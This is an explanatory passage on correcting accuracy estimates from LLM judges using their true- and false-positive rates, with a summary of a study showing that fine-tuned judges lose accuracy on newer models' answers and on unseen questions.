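With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 60% appears as a fall from 84% to 66%. An operator who tolerates drops of up to 20 points would see a drop of only 18 points and take no action.

Solving for θ corrects this:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For p = 0.66, the formula correctly gives 60%. It remains valid when the share of correct answers changes, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that other corrections can fail when that share changes. For example, if the judge's score was 6 points too low in the original data and the operator keeps adding 6 points, the later estimate would be 72%. Prediction-powered monitoring avoids this bias by collecting fresh true labels at every step.

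Estimating q₁ and q₀ also requires human labels. If people check 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the judge scores an unlimited number, the corrected estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 4.3 points. Having people check 200 random current answers, without using the judge, would give a standard error of 3.5 points. A judge this inaccurate is therefore worth using only if the operator can reuse the checked answers for many later estimates.

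### When the judge's own inputs shift

Reusing the old values assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on new answers. Suppose the model starts writing more convincing wrong answers, and q₀ falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If the true accuracy is 60%, the judge now accepts 74% of answers, and correcting that figure with the old values gives an estimate of 73%.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether language models trained as judges stay accurate as the answers they judge change. Each judge saw a question with one right and one wrong answer, both written by the same model, and had to choose the right one. The researchers trained three models as judges, with three training methods, on answers from older, weaker models, which had solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They then gave the same judges, without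 further training, answers from newer models, which had solved 42% to 50% of those problems.

On the mathematics problems, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Judges trained on newer answers did better on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so the drop can't be due only to newer answers being harder to judge. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, gained the most from retraining by the most effective method, so size alone did not prevent the drop. Judges trained on newer answers also did about as well on older answers as judges trained on older ones.

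Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on questions from their training data and on new questions from the same collection, using fresh answers to both. Nearly every judge did worse on the new questions. Because both sets came from the same source, a test for distribution shift would have had little to detect. A better explanation for the drop is that the judges had learned particular questions. An operator should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on questions it did not train on.

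The results on newer answers matter to anyone who upgrades a language model and uses an old judge to compare the two versions. The upgrade changes the judge's inputs, so the judge's error rates may differ between the versions. To compare them fairly, the operator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each version, using a sample of its answers that people have checked.
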